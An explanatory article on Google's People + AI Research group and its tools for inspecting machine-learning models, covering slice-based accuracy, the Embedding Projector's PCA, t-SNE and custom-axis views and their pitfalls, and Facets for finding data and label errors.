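# Google's People + AI Research initiative and its tools for inspecting machine-learning models

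## What PAIR set out to do, and what it means to inspect a model

People + AI Research, or PAIR, is a research group that Google announced on 10 July 2017 to study how people build, understand and use machine-learning systems. It began inside Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research team, under the data-visualization specialists Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg. The group is best known for free, open-source software that displays a model's data and predictions so that people can look for faults in them. Facets (2017) shows training data. The What-If Tool (2018) lets a user change an input and see the effect on the prediction, and the Language Interpretability Tool (2020) offers similar functions for models that process text. Before PAIR existed, its founders had released the Embedding Projector, a tool for viewing the representations a model learns.

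### How a good score can mislead

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input into a prediction using many numbers, called parameters, that no programmer chose by hand. For example, a model might estimate from a census record whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each record is a datapoint, the age, occupation and weekly working hours in it are features, and the model's output, "above" or "below", is the prediction. To train the model, engineers collect many records for which they already know the answer. A training procedure runs these training data through the model, measures how far the predictions fall from the known answers, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the model works to some degree, but the engineers have no list of rules they could read to find out why.

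Engineers then need to know how well the model works. A model can do well on its training data merely by memorising it, so they keep some records, the test data, out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of test records it predicts correctly.

Accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor performance on part of the data. Suppose a model gets 950 of the 1,000 census records in the test data right, an accuracy of 95%, and 50 of the 1,000 people are self-employed. These 50 records form a slice, a subset defined by the value of a feature. If the model gets only 30 of them right, its accuracy on the slice is 60%, compared with 96.8% (920 of 950) on the other records. The slice makes up a twentieth of the data but contains 20 of the 50 errors. The chance of a wrong prediction is 40% for a self-employed person and about 3% for everyone else, so the overall figure of 95% describes neither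 group well.

In general, if a slice makes up a fraction $w$ of the data, and the accuracy is $a$ inside the slice and $b$ outside it, the overall accuracy is

$$A = w\,a + (1-w)\,b.$$

When $w$ is small, a large drop in $a$ barely changes $A$. If the model in the example got every self-employed person wrong, its accuracy would still be 92%. A model can also be less accurate in a new place because $w$ is different there. In a town where 30% of people are self-employed, the same model, with the same accuracy on each group, would be right about 86% of the time.

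The effect matters most when engineers choose between models. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes how practitioners in production have to judge whether a new version is good enough to replace the current one, and how metrics over the whole evaluation set can hide deviations on meaningful sub-populations. A new census model might get 955 records right, five more than the old one, while its score on the self-employed drops from 30 to 25. Engineers who compared only the totals would choose the new version. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) adds that such slices of the data are especially hard to identify when practitioners have no group labels to divide it by.

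Scoring slices brings a problem of its own, which is that small slices give bad scores by luck. The standard check imagines drawing the slice at random from the test data. If the model is right on $K$ of $N$ test datapoints, the probability that a random draw of $n$ datapoints contains exactly $x$ right ones is

$$P(x) = \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Adding this up over every result at least as bad as the observed one gives a p-value. *FreaAI* (2021) has a worked case in which the model is right on 14 of 21 datapoints, or 66.7%. This is worse than its overall record, but the p-value is about 0.19, so random draws would do as badly nearly one time in five. With 28 right out of 42, the accuracy is the same but the p-value falls to about 0.04, under the customary threshold of 0.05. In the census example, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the errors on the 50 self-employed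 people, since a random 50 would contain two or three errors and this slice contains 20. If the slice had only five people and two errors, the p-value would be about 0.02, but an engineer who scans a hundred slices of five should expect to find about two like it by chance.

Ten features with ten values each give 100 slices by single values and another 4,500 by pairs, so one approach is to have software search for the slices that deserve attention. According to *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (2021), a program called Slice Finder reports a slice only if a person can read its definition (for example "Gender=Male and Age=20-30"), the model is less accurate on it than on the rest of the data by a large and statistically significant margin, and it is big enough to affect the overall score. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) argues for automating the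 search because practitioners often don't know enough to name every weak slice in advance, even after exploring the data for a long time. PAIR instead built displays to help people explore the data faster and more fruitfully.

### Data, behaviour and internals

A person who suspects that something is wrong with the census model can look in several places, starting with the data. The training data may contain hardly any self-employed people, or the income figures for them may be unreliable. Checking for such problems is easy because it doesn't require a model, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the data. It is also the only way to find a group that is missing from both the training and test data, since there is no slice for that group on which to score the model.

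An engineer can also inspect the model's behaviour, meaning the predictions it makes for given inputs. They can score each slice, or change only the occupation in one self-employed person's record and see whether the prediction flips. This is black-box inspection, and it works on any model the engineer can run, even if they don't understand its parameters. It covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and it can show that a prediction depends on occupation but not how the model computes that prediction.

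A model's internals are its parameters and the intermediate numbers it calculates between input and prediction. The Embedding Projector displays some of these numbers. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and tests the explanation by changing those parts.

Most of PAIR's early software deals with data and behaviour. Viégas's lecture slides *Data Visualization for Machine Learning* follow much the same order, covering Facets, then the What-If Tool, which she described as "code-free ML probing", and then the high-dimensional spaces inside models. She advised people at the first stage to "Debug your data before debugging your model".

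### The founders and the method they brought

Viégas trained as a designer and earned a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab, while Wattenberg trained in mathematics and computer science. They began working together in 2003, according to the Harvard engineering school's announcement *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*. They led IBM's Visual Communication Lab, founded a small studio called Flowing Media, and moved to Google in 2010. Both later took chairs at Harvard, intending to give up PAIR's daily management but still help set its direction.

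One of their first joint projects, on Wikipedia, shows the method that PAIR would later apply to machine learning. In 2003 Wikipedia was two years old, anyone could edit it, and it was not obvious why it worked. The site kept every version of every article in a long list that was tedious to read. *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, by Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, turned the list into a picture. Each version of an article becomes a vertical line, as long as the text, with a colour for each author. Shaded bands join the passages that survive from one version to the next, so a deletion or an insertion appears as a gap.

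They examined more than 70 article histories this way. In the history of the article on abortion, black gashes showed where someone had wiped the page. The gashes vanished when the researchers spaced the versions by date instead of evenly, because other editors had restored the text too quickly for the deletions to show. In other histories, a zigzag marked two sides undoing each other's edits. The zigzag in the article on chocolate came from an argument over whether a certain kind of surrealist sculpture exists, as Wattenberg recounts on his page *History Flow*.

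Viégas and colleagues wrote that examining pages by hand "has obvious limitations", so they also queried the whole archive, which held 130,596 content pages. They counted as a mass deletion any version at least 90% smaller than the article's previous maximum, excluding redirects and the work of administrators, and found 3,574. The median survival time was 2.8 minutes for these deletions, compared with 90.4 minutes for all revisions. Since some of the deletions looked well meant, they also examined the 47 that left a particular obscenity behind, which had a median of 1.7 minutes. These results supported what they had seen in the pictures. But the mean survival time of a mass deletion was 7.7 days, which implies that a minority stayed up for a very long time, a pattern that 70 pictures could easily miss.

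A second project, Many Eyes, widened the audience. IBM ran it from 2007 to 2015 as a free website where anyone could upload data, make an interactive chart and discuss it with others. Wattenberg explains on the project's page, *Many Eyes*, that the aim was to "democratize" visualization, and that charts were meant to start conversations as well as help individuals make discoveries. A later project, the wind map, was a moving picture of surface winds over the United States. Harvard SEAS reports Viégas's account of a meteorologist with 25 years in the field, who told the map's makers that it had helped him see differences in wind patterns he had not grasped from the same kind of data before. "That's what I want to do," she added. This anecdote from the map's designer is much weaker evidence than the Wikipedia count, but it is a fair statement of the ambition.

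### The July 2017 announcement

Wattenberg and Viégas wrote in *PAIR* (2017), the blog post that launched the group, that it would study the "human side" of AI, release open-source tools and publish research. They divided the work by audience. For engineers and researchers, they asked what tools and teaching materials would make machine-learning systems easier to build and understand. For domain experts, such as doctors, technicians, designers, farmers and musicians, they asked how AI could support their existing work. For everyday users, they asked how to make AI inclusive and whether design could open up uses that nobody had thought of.

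The most distinctive proposal in Wattenberg and Viégas's post was to treat AI as "a material to design with" instead of purely as a technology. They pointed to computer graphics, where technical advances led to new kinds of interface and application as well as better pictures. A designer who treats AI this way needs to know how it behaves in use, including where it fails. The post also argued that there is a stronger need in machine learning than in ordinary software engineering to "debug not just code, but data too", so PAIR's first tools were the two parts of Facets, both aimed at the very start of the process. Vanian (2017), in *This Is How Google Wants to 'Humanize' Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Fortune, gave as the reason that conventional testing fails on software that constantly changes with the data it takes in. That is a little too strong, since many models stay fixed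 once training ends. But fixed models are also hard to debug, because when a prediction is wrong there is no faulty line of code to find.

PAIR launched with 12 full-time staff, a small team for such a programme, according to Engadget's *Google's 'PAIR' project wants AI and humans to get along* and 9to5Google. They were to work with product groups across Google and with two visiting academics, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT, whose subjects were science and education. Vanian noted that the founders had not explained how PAIR would help doctors or farmers. He also contrasted the talk of inclusion with some academics' complaint that large companies, including Google, were hoarding AI talent.

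The founders' earlier projects and the 2017 post reflect a belief that people who can see and manipulate a model's data and predictions will notice failures that summary metrics miss, though the founders did not put it in one sentence. Wattenberg came close when he told Harvard SEAS that visualization is "something that makes humans smarter". The Wikipedia study supports part of this belief well. Looking at the display led to a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test, and counting then confirmed it. But a wiped page is very easy to spot, and the people looking had designed the display themselves. An engineer using somebody else's tool to find a subtle failure on one slice of data in several thousand has a harder job.

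### Work beyond the inspection tools

PAIR also wrote for people who will never inspect a model. Its main publication of this kind is the *People + AI Guidebook*, released on 8 May 2019 and revised in May 2021. The guidebook is written for user-experience professionals and product managers, and its six chapters follow the development of a product. The first covers whether users have a need that AI can meet, and the reward function, which is the measure of success that the system will optimize. The second covers data. The others cover what users expect of a system that changes over time, whether and how to show them the model's confidence, how they can correct the system, and what should happen when it fails. Each chapter has a worksheet, and the later edition added design patterns, which are short pieces of guidance with examples.

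According to Google PAIR, the Guidebook's recommendations draw on academic research and on the experience of more than a hundred people in Google's product teams and in industry. The accompanying case studies come from teams that had used the advice in their own products. The Guidebook therefore records what practitioners believe works. A controlled comparison of products built with and without it would provide stronger evidence of whether its advice works.

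Viégas's team also helped bring machine learning into the web browser with TensorFlow.js, a software library, and made teaching materials for non-experts, according to Stanford HAI's *Fernanda Viégas*. The group gave grants to academics and held public meetings. The first was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 26 September 2017, and about 100 people attended, perhaps half of them from Google, by the estimate in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Google AI Conference* (2017).

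## The Embedding Projector, 2016: looking at learned representations

Google released the Embedding Projector on 7 December 2016, seven months before it announced PAIR. The program runs in a web browser and draws pictures of embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, images or other items. Smilkov (2016) wrote in *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* that the tool was meant to let researchers explore how a model interprets its data. Reading the numbers directly is impractical because each list often has hundreds of them.

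A model can only calculate with numbers, so it keeps a separate list of, say, 200 numbers for each word. Using each word's position in the dictionary would not help, because neighboring words may have nothing in common. The numbers in the lists are parameters, which start out random and change during training. If the model's task is to predict which words occur near each other, "cat" and "kitten" call for nearly the same predictions, so training tends to give them nearly the same list, even though nobody labels the two as related.

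A list of two numbers specifies a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 200 specifies a point in a space of 200 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but distances in it are easy to calculate. The Euclidean distance between lists $a$ and $b$ is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2}$. The cosine distance, $1 - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$, depends only on the angle between $a$ and $b$ as vectors, not on their magnitudes.

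A single number in a word's embedding usually means nothing by itself, unlike an age or a number of working hours in a census record. Only the positions of the embeddings relative to each other matter. Older software for exploring high-dimensional data tended to assume that each dimension was meaningful, which is one reason the Google team built the Embedding Projector.

### What engineers wanted to see

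To learn what a tool for exploring embeddings should do, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (*Embedding Projector*, 2016) held informal interviews with engineers and researchers at Google and looked at how people used the company's internal tools. Many users wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours. For example, someone who has built a song recommender might check that the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love", another Led Zeppelin song, and not "Let It Go" from *Frozen*.

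Several people wanted to see the overall shape of an embedding and any large clusters of points that lie closer to each other than to the rest. Users also liked the idea of finding meaningful directions. Earlier research on word embeddings had found that subtracting the point for "man" from the point for "woman" gives a direction that represents something like "female". Smilkov and colleagues knew of no tool that helped people look for such directions.

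The Embedding Projector shows the data in the middle, with a panel on the left for choosing colours and labels and a panel on the right for searching and listing neighbours. Users can upload their own data or open the parameters of a model made with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The 2016 version offered three ways to reduce the data to two or three dimensions.

### Principal component analysis

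Principal component analysis (PCA) works like casting a shadow of the cloud of points, turned to make the shadow as spread out as possible. A flat fish, for example, casts only a thin line when held edge-on to a lamp, but casts its full outline when its side faces the lamp.

More exactly, the program subtracts the average point $\bar{x}$ from every point and finds the direction $u_1$ along which the results vary most. It then finds the direction $u_2$ of greatest variation among those at right angles to $u_1$, and so on. A point $x$ appears in the picture at

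$$\big(u_1\cdot(x-\bar{x}),\; u_2\cdot(x-\bar{x})\big).$$

A PCA view keeps straight lines straight and never lengthens distances, so two points are at least as far apart in the embedding as they are in the view. Points that touch in the view may still be very far apart in the embedding, because the view omits differences along the directions it doesn't show.

The Embedding Projector calculates the top ten principal components and lets the user plot any two or three of them. How much of the variation they capture depends on the data. If a 200-dimensional embedding varied equally in all directions, two components would capture 1% of the variation and all ten would capture 5%. Variation in real embeddings is less even, and Smilkov and colleagues recommend PCA for viewing global shape. But a distinction that affects only a few items may lie entirely outside the top ten components, in which case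 no PCA view of the full dataset will show it.

### t-SNE

t-SNE, or t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to keep each point's neighbours beside it and cares much less about long distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, begin by turning distances into probabilities. Imagine that point $i$ picks one other point as its neighbour, and that it prefers nearby ones. The probability that it picks point $j$ is

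$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\left(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If $\sigma_i$ is 1 and there are three other points, at distances 1, 2 and 3, the exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which gives probabilities of about 81%, 18% and 1%.

The user doesn't set these widths directly. They choose one number, the perplexity, and the program adjusts $\sigma_i$ for each point until

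$$2^{H_i} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

If a point is equally likely to pick any of $k$ others, its perplexity is exactly $k$, so perplexity works as a rough count of neighbours. In the example with three points it is about 1.7. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range. Points in crowded regions get a smaller $\sigma_i$ than points in empty regions, so that each has about the same number of effective neighbours.

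The program next averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ points, and scatters the points at random near the centre of a blank map. From their positions $y$ on the map it calculates a second set of probabilities,

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}},$$

and then moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

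Because $p_{ij}$ multiplies each term, the penalty is large when neighbours in the original space end up far apart on the map and small when distant points end up close together.

The formula for the map falls off much more slowly with distance than the one for the original space. At a distance of 3, $(1+9)^{-1}$ is 0.1, whereas $e^{-9}$ is about 0.0001. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the slower formula because a flat map has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from each other, but on a sheet of paper only three can. The slower fall-off lets moderately distant points be placed far apart on the map with little penalty, which produces the white gaps between clusters typical of t-SNE pictures.

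Smilkov's example was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. In a t-SNE view of 10,000 of them, a developer can colour the points by their true labels and see whether images of the same digit appear close together.

### Custom axes

The third method lets the user choose the direction. They type two text searches, and the program finds the centroid, or average point, of the items that match each one. If the centroids are $c_A$ and $c_B$, the axis is $v = c_B - c_A$, and each point $x$ appears along it at

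$$s(x) = \frac{x\cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

(Dividing by the length of $v$ only fixes the scale.)

Suppose an embedding has just two dimensions and holds a few phrases from emails. "Thanks." is at (1, 0) and "Sounds good." is at (3, 2), so the centroid of the phrases ending in a full stop is (2, 1). "Thanks!" is at (4, 4) and "Sounds good!" is at (6, 6), so their centroid is (5, 5). The axis from the first centroid to the second is (3, 4), which has length 5. Projected onto this axis, the two phrases with full stops land at 0.6 and 3.4, and the two with exclamation marks at 5.6 and 8.4. A fifth phrase, "See you soon", at (4, 2), lands at (12 + 8)/5 = 4, slightly closer to the phrases with full stops. A phrase at (8, −1) would also land at 4, despite being far from "See you soon" in the embedding, because the view drops everything at right angles to the axis.

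In this made-up case, changing the full stop to an exclamation mark moves either phrase by the same step, (3, 4). Smilkov and colleagues may have seen something similar in real data. They compared phrases ending in full stops with phrases ending in exclamation marks, using about 35,000 common email phrases from Smart Reply, Google's system for suggesting short answers to emails. They report a "surprisingly regular relationship" between the two sets, but give no figure for how regular it was.

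In his announcement, Smilkov similarly placed the 100 nearest neighbours of the phrase "See attachments." on an axis from "yeah" to "yes" to look for a casual and a formal tone. TensorFlow's *TensorBoard* guide did the same for the neighbours of "politics" on an axis from "worst" to "best", with "crisis", "violence" and "conflict" towards one end and "ideas", "science" and "journalism" towards the other.

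These results are plausible, but a custom axis can also separate groups that don't differ. If 100 points are drawn from the same bell curve in each of 200 dimensions and split at random into two groups of 50, the two centroids will differ slightly in every dimension by chance, and these differences add up. On the axis between the centroids, the groups will lie about 2.8 standard deviations apart, with only about one point in twelve on the wrong side of the middle. In general, the gap is about $2\sqrt{D/n}$ standard deviations for $n$ points in $D$ dimensions. With 10,000 points in 200 dimensions it is under 0.3, so the problem is worst for searches that match few items. A user can check for it by building the axis from half of the matching items and seeing whether it also separates the other half.

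Smilkov and colleagues describe a design and some things they noticed while using it. They report no test of whether users found errors in a model, or found them faster with the tool. The official tutorial, TensorFlow's *Visualizing Data using the Embedding Projector in TensorBoard*, has the same weakness. It trains a small model on 25,000 film reviews, notes that "Hitchcock" lies closer to words like "nightmare" and "Anderson" closer to "heart", and explains both by the directors' styles. That explanation was made after seeing the plot, and among thousands of word pieces a reader can find a suitable neighbour for almost any name.

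### How the pictures mislead

Viégas and Wattenberg knew that t-SNE was easy to misread. Some weeks before the release, they and Ian Johnson published *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), an interactive essay in Distill that applies the method to artificial data with a known shape.

When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE drew them at about the same size, because its adjustable widths $\sigma_i$ stretch dense regions and shrink sparse ones. Distances between clusters were also unreliable. In an example with three clusters of 50 points, where one pair was five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement well. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested did. At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE also drew what looked like dramatic clusters from 500 points sampled at random from a single cloud in 100 dimensions. The essay recommends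 comparing plots at several perplexities and running t-SNE until the picture stops changing.

Later work has found problems that this advice doesn't solve. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE picture doesn't show how well separated the clusters are in the data. This is because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction for $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. Suppose the distance between any two points is 1 inside a cluster and 10 across clusters, so that the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 10,000 to both changes the distances to 100.005 and 100.5. Every point is now nearly as far from its own cluster as from the other one, but t-SNE treats the two datasets identically and can draw the same two separate groups for both.

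t-SNE can still be useful despite their result. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that data with round, well-separated clusters do produce a clustered picture, so the problem is in inferring the data's structure from the picture. They also note that ignoring a constant shift may help filter out noise in high-dimensional data.

t-SNE's treatment of outliers matters more to someone looking for a model's faults. Each point's probabilities add up to 1 however far it is from the others, so t-SNE has to put it close to something, and a corrupted image or a strange sentence may not show up as a lone dot. Bergam and colleagues took a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. The frauds are outliers by several standard measures. PCA kept most of them apart from the other transactions, but t-SNE mixed them in.

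They also tested embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the picture's clusters intact, so a reader would have had no sign that a third of the points didn't belong. But adding 220 points designed to sit close to many articles at once halved a standard score of how well the picture separated the topics. Ordinary data will rarely contain points like these, so the outliers are the more realistic worry.

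The tool has since gained UMAP, a 2018 projection method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network. PAIR's guide *Understanding UMAP* reports that UMAP took under 3 minutes on the 70,000 MNIST images, compared with 45 for a common version of t-SNE, and that it tends to preserve global structure better. UMAP has the same kind of faults as t-SNE. In small trials by Bergam and colleagues, a UMAP picture looked much the same after they had nearly erased the clusters in the data, although UMAP resisted a single badly placed point better than t-SNE did.

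Because t-SNE and UMAP both involve chance, a natural check is to run them again. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets. On others, the picture is extremely stable even though the method is fitting noise, so agreement between runs proves little. As remedies, the paper explores taking the median of many projections and slightly perturbing the data before each one. It also describes a project to sequence the genomes of a million Americans, which was criticised for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The groups looked well defined only because of the method.

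These misreadings are common among professionals. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers in which researchers built or used visual-analysis systems with such projections. It concluded from earlier experiments that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, cluster density or how cleanly two classes separate. People often judge class separation from these projections to explain how a model tells classes apart, and an engineer who colours digits by label is doing something close to this. The review also found that 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of projection.

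Jeon and colleagues seem to disagree with Bergam and colleagues about outliers because they use the word differently. Jeon and colleagues' review mostly uses it for points on the edge of a cluster, whose membership is in doubt, while Bergam and colleagues' proofs concern points far from everything else. t-SNE may well show the first kind, but it is a bad way to look for the second.

### Checking a picture inside the tool

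The Embedding Projector's best safeguard against a misleading projection is its list of neighbours. When a user clicks on a point, the program lists the nearest points with their distances and highlights them in the picture. The live site labels the list "Nearest points in the original space", so the distances come from the embedding and not from the flattened picture. If the highlighted points are scattered across the view, the user can see that the projection has separated points that are close together in the embedding. Google's beginners' exercise *Embeddings* has learners use the list for this reason, and warns that true neighbours may appear far apart in three dimensions.

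The Embedding Projector at first measured distances only in the original high-dimensional space, according to *Interactive supervision with TensorBoard* (Luus, 2017). Luus's team at IBM then added the option of choosing neighbours in the PCA or t-SNE projection, to help people label many items at once. Neighbours chosen this way reflect the projection's distortions.

Even the default list of neighbours can be inexact. In 2019 a user complained that the tool's cosine distances didn't match those from another program. A maintainer posting as dsmilkov replied that, for speed, the tool first randomly reduces data to 200 dimensions, which could lose information. A standard random projection of that size typically changes a distance by about 5%, which can reorder neighbours at similar distances but not displace a clear one. The exchange is copied on Lightrun's *Tensorboard Projector* page.

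He also advised turning off the "Sphereize Data" option, which moves the centre of the data to the origin and scales every point to length one. He thought this would change the cosine distances but shouldn't change the ranking of neighbours. Scaling does preserve the ranking, but moving the centre can change it. For example, the points (1, 1) and (3, 3) lie in the same direction from the origin but in opposite directions from a centre at (2, 2), so a point's closest neighbour can become its most distant one.

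The projector also had a bug in a nearest-neighbour routine, which calculated cosine distance as if every vector had length one. Long vectors could therefore appear closer than they were. The *Embedding Projector* page on GitHub records the correction. Engineers who plan to act on a list of neighbours should recalculate the distances themselves, which takes a few lines of code.

The "Isolate Points" button provides a different check by running PCA or t-SNE on only the points the user selects, whether by search, by closeness to a chosen point or by drawing a sphere around them. This can reveal a good deal, because PCA on 100 words about politics captures the differences between those words rather than the biggest differences in the whole vocabulary. It also partly makes up for the limit of ten components. Selecting by search or neighbour list is safer than selecting by eye, because a subset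 picked from a misleading picture will repeat the mistake.

Switching between projections also helps, since PCA and t-SNE fail in different ways. If fifty unusual transactions stand apart under PCA but not under t-SNE, the difference is a reason to look at the records. The tool runs t-SNE and UMAP on only a sample of large datasets, so a rare item may be missing from those views.

The site also links to the Distill essay beside the t-SNE controls, but a study by Jeon and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. They interviewed 12 researchers who use projections and eight who study them, and concluded that warnings published mainly as academic papers had not changed practice. They count the Distill essay and PAIR's guide to UMAP among those warnings. Some users regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism" because reviewers rarely questioned them. The study did not measure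 how people use the Embedding Projector itself, but the tool's users include many researchers of the same kind.

PAIR later built a projector into the Language Interpretability Tool and used projections to study the geometry of BERT, a Google language model.

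## Facets, 2017: looking at the training data

On 17 July 2017, a week after announcing PAIR, Google released Facets, which displays the data a model will learn from, rather than what it has already learned, as the Embedding Projector does. Facets has two parts, Facets Overview, which summarizes each feature of a dataset, and Facets Dive, which shows each datapoint individually. Both run in a web browser or in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results.

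Wexler (2017) argued in the release announcement, *Facets*, that debugging the data is as important in machine learning as debugging the model. A model gets its rules from the training data, so a fault in the data becomes a fault in the model even if the training code is perfect. If a program that exports census records writes 0 for every unknown age, training will run without an error message, and the model will treat the zeros as real ages when it learns to predict earnings. An engineer could spot the zeros by reading the records, but Wexler noted that a dataset can contain hundreds of millions of datapoints, each with hundreds or even thousands of features.

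### Facets Overview

Overview puts numeric features in one table and text features in another, with a row for each feature. The row for a numeric feature such as age shows its minimum, mean, median, maximum and standard deviation, and a histogram with ten equal-width buckets. The row for a text feature such as occupation shows the number of distinct values, the most common value, and a chart of how often each value occurs. Suspicious figures, such as a high share of missing values, appear in red.

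According to PyPI's *facets overview*, the documentation for the tool's Python code, users can sort features by the number of missing values or zeros, with the highest first. This spares them from reading hundreds of rows, but a person still has to judge whether the zeros are right. Most people have no capital gains in a given year, so a column full of zeros is plausible for capital gains but not for age.

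Users can also sort by non-uniformity, which Overview measures with entropy, the same $H$ that t-SNE uses to set its perplexity, calculated here from the share of values in each bucket. Ten equally full buckets give about 3.3 bits, and a single full bucket gives zero. Suppose 999 of 1,000 people are between 17 and 90 years old and a typing error records the last person's age as 999. Each of the ten buckets is then 98 years wide, so everyone else falls into the first, and the entropy is about 0.01 bits. PAIR's *Features Overview*, a tutorial on the same tables inside the later What-If Tool, recommends sorting by non-uniformity to find outliers of this kind.

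When the user loads two datasets, Overview can also sort features by how much they differ between the two. The documentation specifies a chi-square test for the shape of the distributions. One common form of that comparison, for shares $p_i$ in one dataset and $q_i$ in the other, is

$$D = \sum_i \frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{p_i+q_i}.$$

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 2 if the datasets have no value in common. For a dataset with 5% self-employed people and another with 30%, it is about 0.22.

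Wexler's example compares the training and test parts of the census income data. When the text features are sorted by distance, the label comes first. The training data use "<=50K" and ">50K", but the test data add a full stop to each label, giving "<=50K." and ">50K.". A computer treats these as different values, so the formula above would give a distance of 2, the maximum.

Wexler wrote only that the mismatch would spoil the evaluation, but how it does so depends on the code. If a program compares the model's predictions directly with the test labels, every prediction counts as wrong, and an accuracy of 0% is an obvious sign of a fault. But many programs first convert labels to numbers, with 1 for ">50K" and 0 for anything else. Then all the test records become 0, and a model that predicts ">50K" for a fifth of the people scores 80%, which looks reasonable. The fault is immediately visible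 in Overview's chart but could take days to find from the score.

The same comparison can reveal training-serving skew, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The engineer has to record the data from use and load them beside the training data. If the model were used in a town where 30% of people are self-employed, the employment row would show the difference before anyone evaluated the model there.

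Overview examines features one at a time, however, so it can miss differences in how they combine. Suppose that half the people in both the training data and the data the model meets in use are women, and half work part-time. All the part-time workers might be women in the training data and men in use. Overview would show the same bars for both datasets, even though the training data included no part-time men or full-time women.

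### Facets Dive

Dive can show combinations because it draws each datapoint as a separate mark, or as a small picture if the data are images. The user picks one feature to divide the marks into rows, another to divide them into columns, and optionally a third to colour them. Dive groups continuous values such as ages into ranges. Each cell of the grid is a slice, so the user can see how many datapoints it has and click on any of them to see everything the dataset contains about it.

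Wexler's demonstration shows all 16,281 people in the census test data at once, coloured by household role and arranged by age and marital status. The project's website, *Facets*, suggests splitting the records by years of education and colouring them by income, which shows that higher earners become more common as education rises. This is a good way to learn the controls, but the pattern was already well known.

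Dive is more useful for debugging a model when the file also includes the model's predictions. If the rows are the true labels and the columns are the predicted ones, the grid is a confusion matrix, with correct predictions on the diagonal and one type of mistake in every other cell. A confusion matrix usually contains counts, such as 30 cats classified as frogs, but Dive shows the 30 pictures in the cell. RARE Technologies (2017), a consultancy outside Google, did the same with text, loading newsgroup messages along with their expected and predicted categories.

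### The frog labelled as a cat

Wexler's best-known example uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, including cats and frogs. The PAIR team arranged images from it in a grid by dataset label and predicted label. The model had classified a small percentage of the cats as frogs. When the team opened that cell, they found that one of the pictures was of a frog that had been mislabelled as a cat.

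When a model and a label disagree, either may therefore be wrong, and an error count can't show which. Engineers who trusted the count might have collected more pictures of cats or adjusted the training when they needed to correct one label. The display could be simple because sorting the large collection into cells left only a handful of pictures to check, and anyone who knows what a frog looks like could spot the wrong label.

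But one error in a dataset of this size doesn't show that label errors are common or that they affect anything. If the frog is among the collection's 10,000 test images, correcting its label changes a model's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Wexler didn't say how many images the team examined or how many errors they missed, and the team had built the tool themselves. A plain list of the images labeled as cats that the model classified as frogs might have revealed the error just as well.

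The method also depends on the model being right where the label is wrong. If the model had classified the frog as a cat, the picture would have been on the diagonal, among the correct predictions, where few people would look for it. This is a serious risk with training data, because a model can memorise a wrong label and repeat it.

### Algorithms that rank the suspects

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller systematically searched ten widely used image, text and audio datasets for label errors. Their method, confident learning, also starts from disagreements between a model and the labels.

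The method first needs predictions for images whose labels the model hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat them. To get these, the researchers split a dataset into parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the others, or used a model that somebody else had trained on separate data. The method then estimates how often each class gets mistaken for each other class, which gives an estimate $\rho$ of the share of wrong labels. Finally, it scores every datapoint by its margin,

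$$\hat{p}(\text{given label}) - \max_{\text{other labels}} \hat{p}(\text{label}),$$

and flags the worst $\rho n$ of the $n$ datapoints. If a model gives a picture labelled "cat" a 5% probability of being a cat and 90% of being a frog, the margin is −0.85. A picture with 40% for cat and 45% for dog has a margin of −0.05, so it is a much weaker suspect.

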